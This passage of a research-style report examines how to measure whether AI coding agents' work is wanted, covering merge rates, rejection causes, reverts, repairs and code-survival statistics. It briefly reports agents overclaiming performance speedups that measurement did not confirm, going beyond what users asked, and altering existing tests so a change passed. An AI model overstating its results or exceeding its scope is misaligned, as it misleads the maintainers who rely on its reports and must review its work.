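Both figures also depend on a language model to label which conversations failed. The most common type of unvoiced failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly. But people also leave once they have what they need, as some users who interrupted Claude Code did. Potts and Sudhof checked their labels by comparing two language models, which agreed on 94 percent of them. This agreement shows that the models applied the definitions consistently, but it doesn't establish that the users were dissatisfied.

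Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message conversations to see whether they fail in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were still unvoiced. The finding about unvoiced failures is weak evidence because no user read the new answers, so nobody could have complained. A more useful result is that models have become more likely to do more than the user asked for. Reviewing models flagged this in 17.2 percent of the original answers and 27.9 percent of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

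### Documents, messages and other work without commits

Users probably complain less often outside software development. In Potts and Sudhof's data, openly voiced failures were most strongly associated with software development, while creative writing was associated with what they call the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to something other than what the user meant. Programmers can run code and see it fail, but no such test shows that a paragraph is dull or slightly misdirected.

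These other kinds of work matter because software engineering accounts for only about half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public programming interface. A log for a document, email or presentation could record events similar to those in a coding session:

| Event | Nearest equivalent in code | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens the file | Looking at the agent's changes | The user may open it only to find out that it is useless |
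| The user edits the text | Overwriting the agent's lines | Some edits add a personal touch to a welcome draft |
| The user sends or publishes it | Committing the code | The user may not have read it carefully |
| The user deletes it | Deleting code before a commit | A draft may have done its job as a source of ideas |
| Nothing further happens | Abandoning the session | The user may have read the answer in the chat and needed no file |

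The hardest choice is what counts as keeping the work. Code enters a project only if a programmer commits it, but an unwanted document stays in its folder until someone deletes it. Suppose an agent drafts 20 emails, and the user sends 12, deletes five and forgets the other three. Counting every email that the user didn't delete gives a retention rate of 75 percent, while counting only those sent gives 60 percent. Sending is the better equivalent of a commit because the user has to decide to do it.

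Researchers can then calculate the share of the agent's words that survive. If the agent drafted 2,000 words and wrote 900 of the 1,200 words in the sent emails, the survival rate within those emails is 75 percent, but only 45 percent of the words it drafted reached a recipient. The second figure corresponds to coding efficiency, except that a full version would also count any words the agent rewrote along the way.

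Matching words is less reliable than matching lines of code. A user may rephrase every sentence of a report but keep its argument, or reverse its conclusion by adding "not". A study could have people compare a sample of drafts with the final versions and record whether the main points remained. It would need users' consent to read the text, or software that compares the versions on users' own computers and sends back only the counts.

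Sending a document unchanged is also weaker evidence of approval than committing code after running it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, and that in some fields it requires the same expertise as doing the work. A busy user may send a contract summary because it looks right. Its recipients then have to review it, and the sender's log doesn't show whether they wanted it.

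## Merged and rejected pull requests

People who receive an unwanted document rarely leave a record of their opinion. Pull requests are different, because someone usually has to merge them or close them. These are real decisions about code the project would have to keep, unlike the hypothetical ones that METR paid maintainers to make. On public GitHub projects, anyone can count them. The basic measure is

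merge rate = pull requests merged ÷ (merged + closed without a merge).

Some studies divide by all pull requests instead, so those still open count as failures.

### Identifying agents' pull requests

Researchers identify an agent's pull requests by the traces it leaves. Most studies of agent pull requests now use AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan built by searching GitHub for three kinds of trace (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025).

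| Trace | Agents found this way | What the search misses |
|---|---|---|
| A bot account that opened the pull request | Devin | Agents that work through the developer's own account |
| The start of the branch name, such as `codex/` | Codex, Copilot, Cursor | Work on a branch with any other name |
| The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | Claude Code | Work by users who turned this line off or deleted it |

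*Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that developers can switch off all such traces in an agent's settings. Projects can also lose co-author lines by accident. Some projects squash a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that the combined commit may not keep those lines. A search of the project's commit history would then miss the agent, even if a search of its pull requests found it.

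The traces are reliable when present. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) checked 500 commits that named an agent as author or co-author and found that all 500 were correctly classified. But that check doesn't measure how many agent commits the search missed.

Undetected agent pull requests can end up in the human comparison group. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) treats a pull request as human if it has no bot author and no agent trace. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests by bots and agents from AIDev's human sample for *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. If projects merge agents' work less often than humans' work, such mislabelling lowers the human merge rate and makes the gap look smaller.

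*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 932,791 pull requests by five agents up to 1 August 2025. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), because it includes the reviews, comments and code. The agents date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their merge rates may not apply to current agents.

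### Merge rates by agent and task

Ehsani and colleagues found that projects had merged 71.5 percent of the 33,596 pull requests. The rates below are percentages of all pull requests, including those still open.

| Agent | Pull requests | All tasks | Documentation | Features | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6 | 92 | 81 | 82 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2 | 74 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0 | 75 | 57 | 57 |
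| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8 | 71 | 54 | 43 |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0 | 61 | 38 | 42 |

Across all agents, projects merged 84 percent of documentation changes but only 64 percent of bug fixes and 55 percent of attempts to improve performance. The overall merge rate was 71.5 percent, but it falls to 50.9 percent without Codex, which produced almost two-thirds of the pull requests.

The choice of agents also explains why Abujadallah and colleagues report a much higher failure rate than Ehsani and colleagues. In Abujadallah and colleagues' study, projects rejected 46.41 percent of bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, whereas 28.5 percent of the pull requests in Ehsani and colleagues' study remained unmerged. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) counts the outcomes of the same bug fixes for each agent, so the difference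 can be traced.

| Pull requests included | Not merged | Rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, five agents, with open ones | 9,582 of 33,596 | 28.5 |
| Fixes, five agents, with open ones | 2,839 of 8,106 | 35.0 |
| Fixes, five agents, without open ones | 2,113 of 7,380 | 28.6 |
| Fixes, four agents (no Codex), without open ones | 1,497 of 3,225 | 46.4 |

Counting only fixes raises the rate, and leaving out open pull requests lowers it by about as much. Almost all of the remaining difference comes from leaving out Codex. Projects rejected only 14.8 percent of the Codex fixes they decided on. Abujadallah and colleagues excluded Codex because AIDev identifies its pull requests only by a "codex" label, and they couldn't tell what the agent had contributed. That is reasonable for a study of why fixes fail, but it means the 46.41 percent rejection rate doesn't apply to coding agents in general.

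### How the mix of tasks changes the ranking

An agent can also have a high merge rate because it mostly does easy work. Suppose two agents each submit 100 pull requests, some for documentation and some for new features.

| | Documentation | Features | Overall merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90, merged at 85 percent | 10, merged at 50 percent | 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 50 = 81.5 percent |
| Agent B | 20, merged at 90 percent | 80, merged at 60 percent | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 percent |

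Agent B does better on both kinds of task but worse overall, because most of its tasks are the harder kind. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A study can avoid it by reporting each kind of task separately, or by weighting both agents' results by the same mix of tasks. If half of each agent's work were documentation, A's rate would be 67.5 percent and B's would be 75 percent.

Agents differ in their mix of tasks. According to counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), bug fixes made up 40 percent of Copilot's pull requests but only 20 percent of Codex's. This difference doesn't explain Codex's higher merge rate, because Copilot's overall rate would still be about 43 percent if it had Codex's mix and kept its own merge rate for each kind of task. The categories are broad, so Codex may have had easier tasks within each one.

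### Why projects reject pull requests

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, tested how often the outcome reflects the agent's work. They took closed pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars and removed those that only bots had reviewed. From the remaining 9,799 they sampled 353 rejected and 364 merged ones. Two people labelled each, using its comments, test results and later commits. The rejections fell into three groups:

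- In 126 cases (35.7 percent), the agent's work had visibly failed. Tests failed, for example, or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work.
- In 110 cases (31.2 percent), the cause was something else, such as a duplicate, a newer change that replaced this one, long inactivity, or a pull request that someone had opened only as a test.
- In 117 cases (33.1 percent), the record showed no reason, often because someone had closed the pull request without comment.

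Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections substantially overstate agents' errors. At least 31.2 percent of rejections did have another cause. But the unexplained rejections may also include bad work, so agent failures could account for anywhere from 35.7 to 68.8 percent of the total. Visible failures account for 48 percent of Codex's rejections but only 24 percent of Devin's, so a rejection is weaker evidence against Devin's code.

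Work rejected for another reason can still be unwanted, as with a duplicate. But the project may sometimes keep the work from a rejected pull request. Ehsani and colleagues describe a pull request that a maintainer closed because another one combined all the related code changes. The closed pull request counts as a rejection even if its code entered the project through the other one.

Four studies have classified rejected or unmerged work from AIDev, with quite different results:

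| Study | Pull requests classified | Faulty code or failed checks (percent) | No reason found (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562, all tasks | 24 | 41 |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353, all tasks | 36 | 33 |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 fixes | 39 | 4 |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 fixes, without Codex | 17 | 49 |

For Ehsani and colleagues, the last column counts pull requests that no person had meaningfully engaged with.

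The last two studies sampled from overlapping sets of fixes, yet one found no reason for 4 percent of rejections and the other for 49 percent. Part of the difference may come from including Codex. Alam and colleagues also checked the linked issues to see whether another pull request had already solved the problem. An earlier fix was the most common reason they found for rejection, at 22.1 percent, ahead of failed tests (18.1 percent) and incorrect or incomplete fixes (15.3 percent). Abujadallah and colleagues labelled only 5.9 percent of their sample as superseded. Some rejections that look unexplained are therefore probably duplicates, which researchers can find only by looking beyond the pull request.

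Pull requests that try to make software faster are also often rejected without explanation. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 of them by six agents, using a later version of AIDev that runs to October 2025. Projects merged 625 and rejected 480, and the other 157 were still open. Nobody gave a reason for 61 percent of the rejections, and 37 percent of the rejections came within a day with no human comment. Devin closed 37 of the rejected pull requests itself, without anyone deciding to reject them, because it closes its own pull requests after seven days of inactivity. No person had commented on 26 of those 37.

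A project's plans may also change while a pull request is waiting. Alam and colleagues found that 8.0 percent of the rejected fixes addressed problems that had become unimportant or that later changes to the code had removed.

A project's policy on AI can also lead to a rejection. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), project policies generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it and a person to take responsibility. A maintainer who rejects a pull request for breaking such a rule may never judge the code. But policies can explain few of the rejections in AIDev. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, checked 316 of its projects and found that only 7 had a stated policy on agents when they received an agent's pull request.

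### Merges without independent approval

The person who merges an agent's work is often the one who requested it. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the requester's account. Qi and colleagues found that, among merged performance fixes, the account that opened the pull request also merged it for 81 percent of Codex's fixes, 95 percent of Cursor's and 84 percent of Claude Code's. Requesters merged 209 of these 306 fixes within an hour, and 97 percent of those 209 had no comment from any person. Copilot and Devin open pull requests through bot accounts, so a different account always merges them, but that account may still belong to the requester.

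A self-merge is evidence that the requester chose to keep the work, but not that anyone else approved it. Self-merging may explain part of Codex's high merge rate, since a requester who controls the project doesn't have to persuade a maintainer.

Many agent pull requests also have no human review on record. Duma and colleagues found that 61.4 percent of the 33,596 in AIDev had no review at all. Only AI tools had reviewed many of the others, so people had reviewed just 16 percent of the total. But in projects that had both agent and human pull requests, people reviewed only 30.1 percent of the agents' and a similar 30.8 percent of the human ones. About 26 percent of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2 percent on human work. Counting every human comment as an evaluation would overstate how closely people examined agents' code.

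Agents' pull requests are also more likely than human ones to be merged almost immediately. Russo found that, in the same projects, 9.6 percent of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes without a review or comment, compared with 2.9 percent of human ones. Some requesters may have read the code before the pull request was opened, which GitHub wouldn't record.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026 and found that 44.3 percent had no human reviewer. Claude Code had the highest merge rate, 91.5 percent, but people had reviewed only a third of its merged pull requests. Cursor's merge rate was 66.4 percent, and people had reviewed 87.5 percent of its merged pull requests. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate with few reviews is a sign of self-merging, not of human approval. Comparing merge rates alone would confuse the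 quality of the work with how closely people checked it.

When a project merges an agent's pull request, it accepts the final version, which may differ from what the agent first submitted. In Peralta and colleagues' sample of 364 merges, the agent had revised its work after feedback in 28 cases, and reviewers had added their own commits in another 28. Most of the rest (288) showed no sign of either. Such involvement was common for Copilot (29 of 49 merges) but almost absent for Codex (1 of 167).

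### Performance fixes accepted without evidence

A maintainer can't tell whether a performance fix works just by reading the code, because someone has to run the program and time it. Qi and colleagues found that only 11 percent of agents' performance fixes came with a performance test or benchmark, and that maintainers were no more likely to accept fixes that included one.

The researchers then measured 30 merged fixes by running the code before and after each change at three workload sizes. Eighteen delivered the speedup the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine made no clear difference or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's output on inputs that the existing tests didn't cover.

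One Codex fix for wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming in wouldn't require computing it again. The project's owner merged the 19-line change after four minutes, without commenting. But the code never sets the field it checks to see whether the stored data is current, so it computes the frequencies again every time.

Qi and colleagues also ran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions included a measurement. Six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, four achieved less, and 13 showed none. These numbers can't be compared with those for merged fixes, because the researchers chose the two samples differently and tested the merged fixes more strictly. Both samples were limited to fixes that the researchers could run. Still, projects merged some fixes that didn't work and rejected some that did.

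Acceptance depended more on the project's past decisions, ranging from 33 percent in projects that had merged few of their earlier agent pull requests to 84 percent in those that had merged nearly all of them. Deletions made up 26 percent of the changed lines in the typical merged fix and 15 percent in the typical rejected one, a difference that held within the same agent and the same project. Maintainers may prefer fixes that replace code to those that only add it.

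### One project with careful review

Russo found that differences between projects account for about 27 percent of the variation in whether agents' pull requests are rejected, compared with 13 percent for human ones. Studying a single project removes this source of variation. In *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), Stephen Toub of Microsoft describes how the company used Copilot's agent on the core of .NET, a software platform that more than seven million developers use each month. Only people with maintainer rights could start the agent, so each of its pull requests began with a request from someone on the project.

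| Who wrote the pull request | Merged | Closed | Open | Merge rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1 |
| Outside contributors | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7 |
| Copilot's agent | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9 |

Toub warns against reading the gap as a difference in ability, because the team gave the agent more limited tasks and left people the ones that needed more judgement. The agent's rate rose from 41.7 percent in May 2025 to about 71 percent in early 2026. Toub attributes the rise to the team learning which tasks to assign and how to write instructions, although newer models may also have helped. The result therefore reflects both how well the agent worked and how well the team used it.

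Of the 253 closed pull requests, 56 changed no lines, because either the requester gave up on the task early or the agent found nothing left to fix. Leaving these out raises the merge rate to 73.1 percent. A study should count them separately because they contain no code to judge.

Some rejected pull requests were useful. One issue proposed that .NET should reject certain odd text-search patterns, such as `^*`, that it had always accepted. The agent made the change cleanly, but it had to alter existing tests to make them pass. Toub saw from those tests that the old behaviour was deliberate, so he closed both the pull request and the issue. He estimates that the attempt saved him several hours of investigation. He had also asked the agent to change how .NET computes one kind of checksum on Windows. That pull request took up a lot of reviewers' time, with more than 20 commits and several rounds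 of feedback, before the team closed it. The merge rate counts both pull requests as the same failure.

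## Reverts and code survival after the merge

A maintainer can merge a pull request and regret it a week later. Merge rates don't reflect this, so researchers also count reverts and measure how long the merged lines stay in the codebase.

### Finding reverts

Git, which most software projects use to keep their history, has a command that undoes a commit by adding a new one. By default, the new commit's message starts with "Revert" and gives the old commit's identifier, so a program can search for these messages and match each revert to the commit it undid.

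This search misses several other ways in which merged work can turn out badly:

- Someone undoes the change by hand. If the maintainer in the date-field example had merged the agent's 400-line fix, they might later delete 395 of the lines in a commit called "Simplify date validation".
- Someone leaves the change in place and adds a fix on top of it.
- The code stays in the project, but nobody uses it.

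A revert doesn't always mean the change was unwanted. A team may undo a good change to get a release out on time and restore it the following week.

The largest count of reverts in agents' pull requests comes from *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026). Of 33,580 pull requests by five agents, 2.66 percent contained at least one reverting commit. Oukay and colleagues describe the reverted work as unsuitable after integration, but they counted commits inside the pull requests, and people normally add those before the merge. Such a commit would usually undo an earlier step in the same pull request, such as an edit that a reviewer disliked. In other cases, the whole pull request may undo something the project merged earlier, possibly written by a person. Neither case shows that a project reverted the pull request being counted, so the 2.66 percent figure does not measure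 how often projects reverted agents' pull requests after merging them. To measure that, researchers would have to search the commits made after each merge for ones that undo it.

The differences between agents fit this reading, since a pull request that nobody revises has few earlier steps to undo. The share ranged from 0.7 percent for Codex to 7.6 percent for Copilot. In Peralta and colleagues' sample of merged pull requests, revisions during review were common for Copilot and almost absent for Codex.

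Oukay and colleagues read 500 commits that reverted agents' work and attributed 22.33 percent to side effects and overengineering, 22.13 percent to code that did not work correctly, and 17.71 percent to poor code quality. People reverted agents' work about as often because it did too much or had side effects as because it didn't work correctly.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports how often people reverted agents' commits and human commits in the same projects, which comes closer to measuring how often people regretted accepting a commit. The revert rate was 1.1 percent for Claude Code and 1.6 percent for people. For two open-source agents, the rates were 0.17 percent for Aider against 0.90 percent for people, and 1.38 percent for OpenHands against 1.03 percent for people. OpenHands was the only agent with a higher rate than people, which Khosravani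 and Mockus suggest may reflect its use in new projects with many experimental commits. They don't explain how they identified reverts, so the comparison within each project is more useful than the absolute rates. Their method also missed most of Codex's work, since they found only 843 Codex commits, whereas AIDev lists 814,522 Codex pull requests.

### How many pull requests a revert study needs

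Reverts are rare, so a study needs a lot of data to tell two rates apart. Suppose one agent's true rate is 2.66 percent and another's is 2.0 percent. The number of pull requests needed from each agent is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Here,

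n = 7.84 × (0.0259 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0066² ≈ 8,200.

Detecting a similar proportional difference between two merge rates, say 60 and 45 percent, would take only about 170 pull requests from each agent. A company with a few hundred agent pull requests can therefore learn something from its merge rate but very little from its revert rate.

Revert rates are hard to estimate precisely, even in large studies. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects for a year. They estimate that people reverted agent-written lines at 1.42 times the rate for human lines, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 3.54, so the true rate for agent-written lines could be lower or higher than the human one.

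The formula also assumes that pull requests are independent, but those in the same project share maintainers and habits, so the real requirement is higher.

### Fixes on top of merged work

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs that a revert count misses. They took 4,505 merged agent pull requests from AIDev and searched the 30 days after each merge for merged pull requests that were labelled as fixes and changed one of the same files. They found at least one for 22.9 percent of the merges. Because a later fix to the same file may be unrelated to the original change, they used a language model, checked against human labels, to judge whether each candidate repaired that change. Only 4.5 percent of the merges had a confirmed repair, so relying on shared files alone would have overstated the rate about fivefold.

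Over the same period, 3.68 percent of agent merges had a confirmed repair, compared with 2.34 percent of human merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed repair were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.39). When an agent's work was repaired, the same agent wrote the repair 69.6 percent of the time.

Both results may be too high because the researchers searched for repairs only among the agent and human pull requests in their dataset, AIDev. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that AIDev has just 6,618 human pull requests from 818 projects, or about eight per project, so many repairs by people must be missing. People made 89 percent of the known repairs to human work, so the gaps probably lower the measured repair rate for human work more than the rate for agents' work.

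A repair also differs from a revert as a sign of what people wanted. Someone who repairs a change has found a fault in it but decided the change is worth keeping.

### How survival analysis works

Reverts and repairs capture only particular events. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include every later change to the code. Unlike simple percentages, it also accounts for the fact that most lines are still unchanged when a study ends.

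The researcher measures a line's survival from the merge to its first later edit or deletion. A program has to follow the line through the project's history to find that change, even when someone moves the line or renames its file. A line that is still unchanged when the study ends is called censored, because the researcher knows only that it survived at least that long.

A Kaplan–Meier curve shows the estimated share of lines that are still unchanged after each length of time. Suppose a project merges 100 lines.

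1. On day 10, someone changes 10 of them, so 90 percent survive.
2. By day 20, the study has ended for 30 of the remaining lines, because the project merged them later than the others. That leaves 60 under observation.
3. On day 30, someone changes 6 of those 60, so 90 percent of them survive.

The estimate for day 30 is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81 percent. Counting the 30 censored lines as survivors would give 84 percent, and leaving them out altogether would give 77 percent. The general formula is

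S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over all times up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of lines changed at time i and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before then.

Researchers usually compare two groups by reporting a hazard ratio. If people change 10 of every 1,000 surviving human-written lines on a given day, and 8 of every 1,000 surviving agent-written lines, the hazard ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer, and a ratio above 1 means people change them sooner. If the confidence interval includes 1, the study hasn't shown a difference.

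Raw survival percentages can mislead. By the end of Xia and Miller's study, 75.8 percent of agent lines and 65.6 percent of human lines had survived, but the agent lines were newer on average, so people had had less time to change them. When the researchers allowed for time and compared code within the same projects, the apparent advantage for agents disappeared, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45).

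A hazard ratio is an average over the whole period, so it can hide changes over time. In the data that Rahman and colleagues later analysed, agents' lines changed slightly sooner than human lines in the first month, but the order had reversed after about two months.

### The same code under 88 analyses

Studies of how long agents' code survives have reached conflicting results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) investigates why by analysing one dataset in 88 ways. The dataset contains 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev projects. The researchers tracked the lines, all merged by the end of July 2025, until the end of that year, so every line had at least five months in which to change.

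Rahman and colleagues grouped Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together because a developer directs their work to some degree, and put Devin in its own group because developers hand it whole tasks. They ran 44 analyses for each group. Half compared the group's code with human code from all the projects, and half compared it only with human code from the same project. The table shows the number of analyses with each result, in the order longer / no clear difference / sooner, where "longer" means the agents' code outlasted human code and "sooner" means the reverse.

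| Agents | Compared with human code from | Every line independent | Errors clustered by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | All projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents | The same project | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin | All projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin | The same project | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

The last two columns use the same code and differ only in how they calculate uncertainty. Suppose a maintainer runs a formatting tool that changes 500 of Devin's lines in one commit. An analysis that treats lines as independent counts this as 500 pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last, although it reflects one decision in one project. Lines in the same project tend to change together, and clustering the errors by repository accounts for this. Clustering widens the confidence interval without changing the estimate.

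Clustering the errors made a large difference for Devin. In the analysis that compared its lines with human lines from all projects, the hazard ratio was 0.90, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 when errors were clustered. Across all the projects, clustering reduced the number of analyses in which Devin's code changed sooner from 15 of 22 to 3.

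The researchers checked whether chance could explain the remaining results. They shuffled the labels on the pull requests, such as "Devin" and "human", 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. About a third of the shuffles gave at least three "sooner" results, so Devin's three are no evidence of a difference. For the supervised agents, fewer than one shuffle in 100 gave as many "longer" results as the real data.

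The finding for supervised agents comes mostly from Copilot, whose code had a hazard ratio of 0.65 (interval 0.46 to 0.95) compared with human code in the same projects. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. All four agents were mid-2025 versions.

Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more. The lack of a clear difference for Devin therefore doesn't show that its code lasts as long as human code.

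### Why the method changes the result

Devin's hazard ratio is especially sensitive to what the researchers count and which pull requests they include. These estimates all compare Devin's code with human code from all projects, with standard errors clustered by repository.

| What the analysis counts | Devin's hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
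| Each line once, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each pull request once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive lines once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Each line once, with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

The largest pull request added 36,537 lines to pdfme, a library for making PDF files. Those lines make up 41.7 percent of all Devin's lines in the study, and people changed only 4.8 percent of them. This pull request makes Devin's code look durable when every line has equal weight, but it has no more influence than a one-line fix when every pull request has equal weight. Either method is acceptable, but researchers have to state which one they used.

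The eight-month requirement has a similar effect because it excludes pull requests merged too late in the year, including the one in pdfme, as the study ended on 31 December 2025. Rahman and colleagues tested whether the longer follow-up mattered by following the same pull requests for only five months. The ratio was still 1.72, so the change in the ratio came from which pull requests remained.

Survival estimates also depend on how a program tracks each line of code. Some programs record a line's position and later check what is there. If someone inserts a line above line 40, the old line 40 becomes line 41, and the program wrongly records a change. In a manual check, 35.9 percent of the changes found this way were real, compared with 98.7 percent when the program followed the line itself. Tracking by position added more false changes to human code than to Devin's, which lowered Devin's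 hazard ratio from 1.29 to 0.99 on the same sample of lines.

Files that nobody maintains by hand can distort the comparison even more. Projects often store copies of other people's libraries or large generated files, and regenerating such a file may change all its lines at once. In this dataset, 96 percent of the lines that the earlier study had flagged as copied or generated came from human pull requests, most of them in one file. With these files included, agents' code seemed to last far longer than human code. Excluding them lowered the share of human lines that people appeared to have changed from 46.5 to 25.0 percent, and most of the agents' advantage disappeared.

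Researchers also have to decide which edits count. One commit in the lingo.dev project restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. Only 17 of the edits altered the structure of the code, while the others changed names, values or formatting. Ignoring such superficial edits across the dataset changed the size of the differences but not their direction. The hazard ratio for supervised agents' code relative to human code in the same projects fell from 0.81 to 0.72, and only the lower figure was statistically significant.

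Finally, projects differ in how often they change any code. Devin's projects had a median of nine contributors, compared with four in the others, so comparing Devin's code with human code from all projects partly compares busy projects with quiet ones. But comparisons within single projects also vary widely. In one project, people changed 17.2 percent of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2 percent of human lines, while in another they changed 73.3 percent of the agents' lines and 1.3 percent of human lines.

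Rahman and colleagues turn these results into a checklist for future studies. In brief, researchers should:

1. Follow each line through moves and renames, and repeat the analysis with a second tracking method.
2. Remove copied and generated files, and report results both per line and per pull request.
3. Separate formatting changes from structural ones.
4. Check automatic labels for why code changed against human labels.
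5. Compare agent and human code within the same projects, and state the smallest difference the study could detect.
6. Cluster errors by repository.
7. State how long they followed the code and which pull requests that excluded.
8. Explain how they identified who made each later change.
9. Test whether the hazard ratio varies over time.
10. Publish the results of all reasonable combinations of these choices.

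### Earlier studies, repeated on the same data

Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of earlier studies to their own data. Popescu and colleagues had checked whether the lines in a pull request's first commit were unchanged up to three weeks later. Kraishan had counted later commits to the file that each pull request changed most. Sawada and colleagues had examined who maintained files that agents created, and Xia and Miller had tracked individual lines of code.

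| Study | Original finding | Result on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Human code survived more often than code from each of five agents | True for Claude Code and Devin, but Codex's and Copilot's code survived more often than human code |
| Kraishan | Less later change for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor than for people; Codex and Devin similar to people | Less for Copilot, but no clear difference for any agent after allowing for the project |
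| Sawada and colleagues | People made about 83 percent of later commits to agents' files | People made 88.2 percent |
| Xia and Miller | No clear difference in how soon people changed agent and human lines | Same conclusion, with a hazard ratio of 0.92 |

These repetitions are approximate because the original studies used other projects and periods, but part of the disagreement clearly comes from method. For example, Popescu and colleagues' approach makes Claude Code's and Devin's code look short-lived when it pools all projects. Within the same projects, only Copilot's code differs clearly from human code, and it lasts longer.

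The studies still disagree about defects. Xia and Miller found that people made corrective changes to agent lines at 1.49 times the rate for human lines, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agent lines and 2.7 percent of human lines. Rahman and colleagues found a corresponding ratio of 0.68 when they identified corrective changes by keywords in commit messages and 1.37 when they used language models, but neither ratio was clearly different from 1.

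The language-model result deserves more weight because the models agreed with human labels much better than the keyword rules did, with a kappa of about 0.7 against 0.38. Their ratio of 1.37 is also close to Xia and Miller's. Together with the higher repair rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, this suggests that agents' code needs somewhat more correction than human code, although the size of the difference is uncertain.

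Review may reduce that burden. Xia and Miller found that the more often a project merged code without review, the sooner people changed its agents' code relative to human code. The hazard ratio was about 6 percent higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that review caused the difference.

### What survival shows about wanted code

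Survival is a poor measure of whether code was wanted, because people mostly change code for reasons other than being unhappy with it. Rahman and colleagues used three language models to classify the 5,303 commits that first changed the lines in their study. By majority vote, about half of the commits added features or adapted the code to new requirements, and roughly another fifth improved existing features. After correction for the models' errors, about one in four fixed a defect, and the share was nearly the same for supervised agents, Devin and people.

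People therefore often change a line because they are building on it. If a project merges an agent's export feature and then extends it to three more file formats, the original lines may be replaced within a month, which is a sign that the feature succeeded.

In a small sample, Devin's quick changes to its own code also came mostly from people asking for more of the same work, rather than from hasty repair. When Devin changed lines it had written, it did so a median of 2.8 days after the merge. The researchers read 20 of these commits and found that seven continued the same feature or fix and another seven were the next step in a series of similar pull requests.

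Unwanted code can also survive because nobody touches it. In an earlier paper, Rahman and colleagues tested how well a file's contents and its history predict whether someone will later change it. A simple model using only the file's size and recent changes ranked a changed file above an unchanged one 78 percent of the time. The best models using the code itself did so about 70 percent of the time. A file's survival thus depends heavily on how active that part of the project is. Lines in test files, for example, last longer than other lines.

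The same paper points out that code may survive because nobody has found its defects yet. For example, the Codex fix for wavesurfer.js was supposed to store data for reuse but never did, and its 19 lines would count as surviving until someone noticed. Over 95 percent of the lines in the pdfme pull request survived, which could mean that the code is excellent or that nobody has needed to open it.

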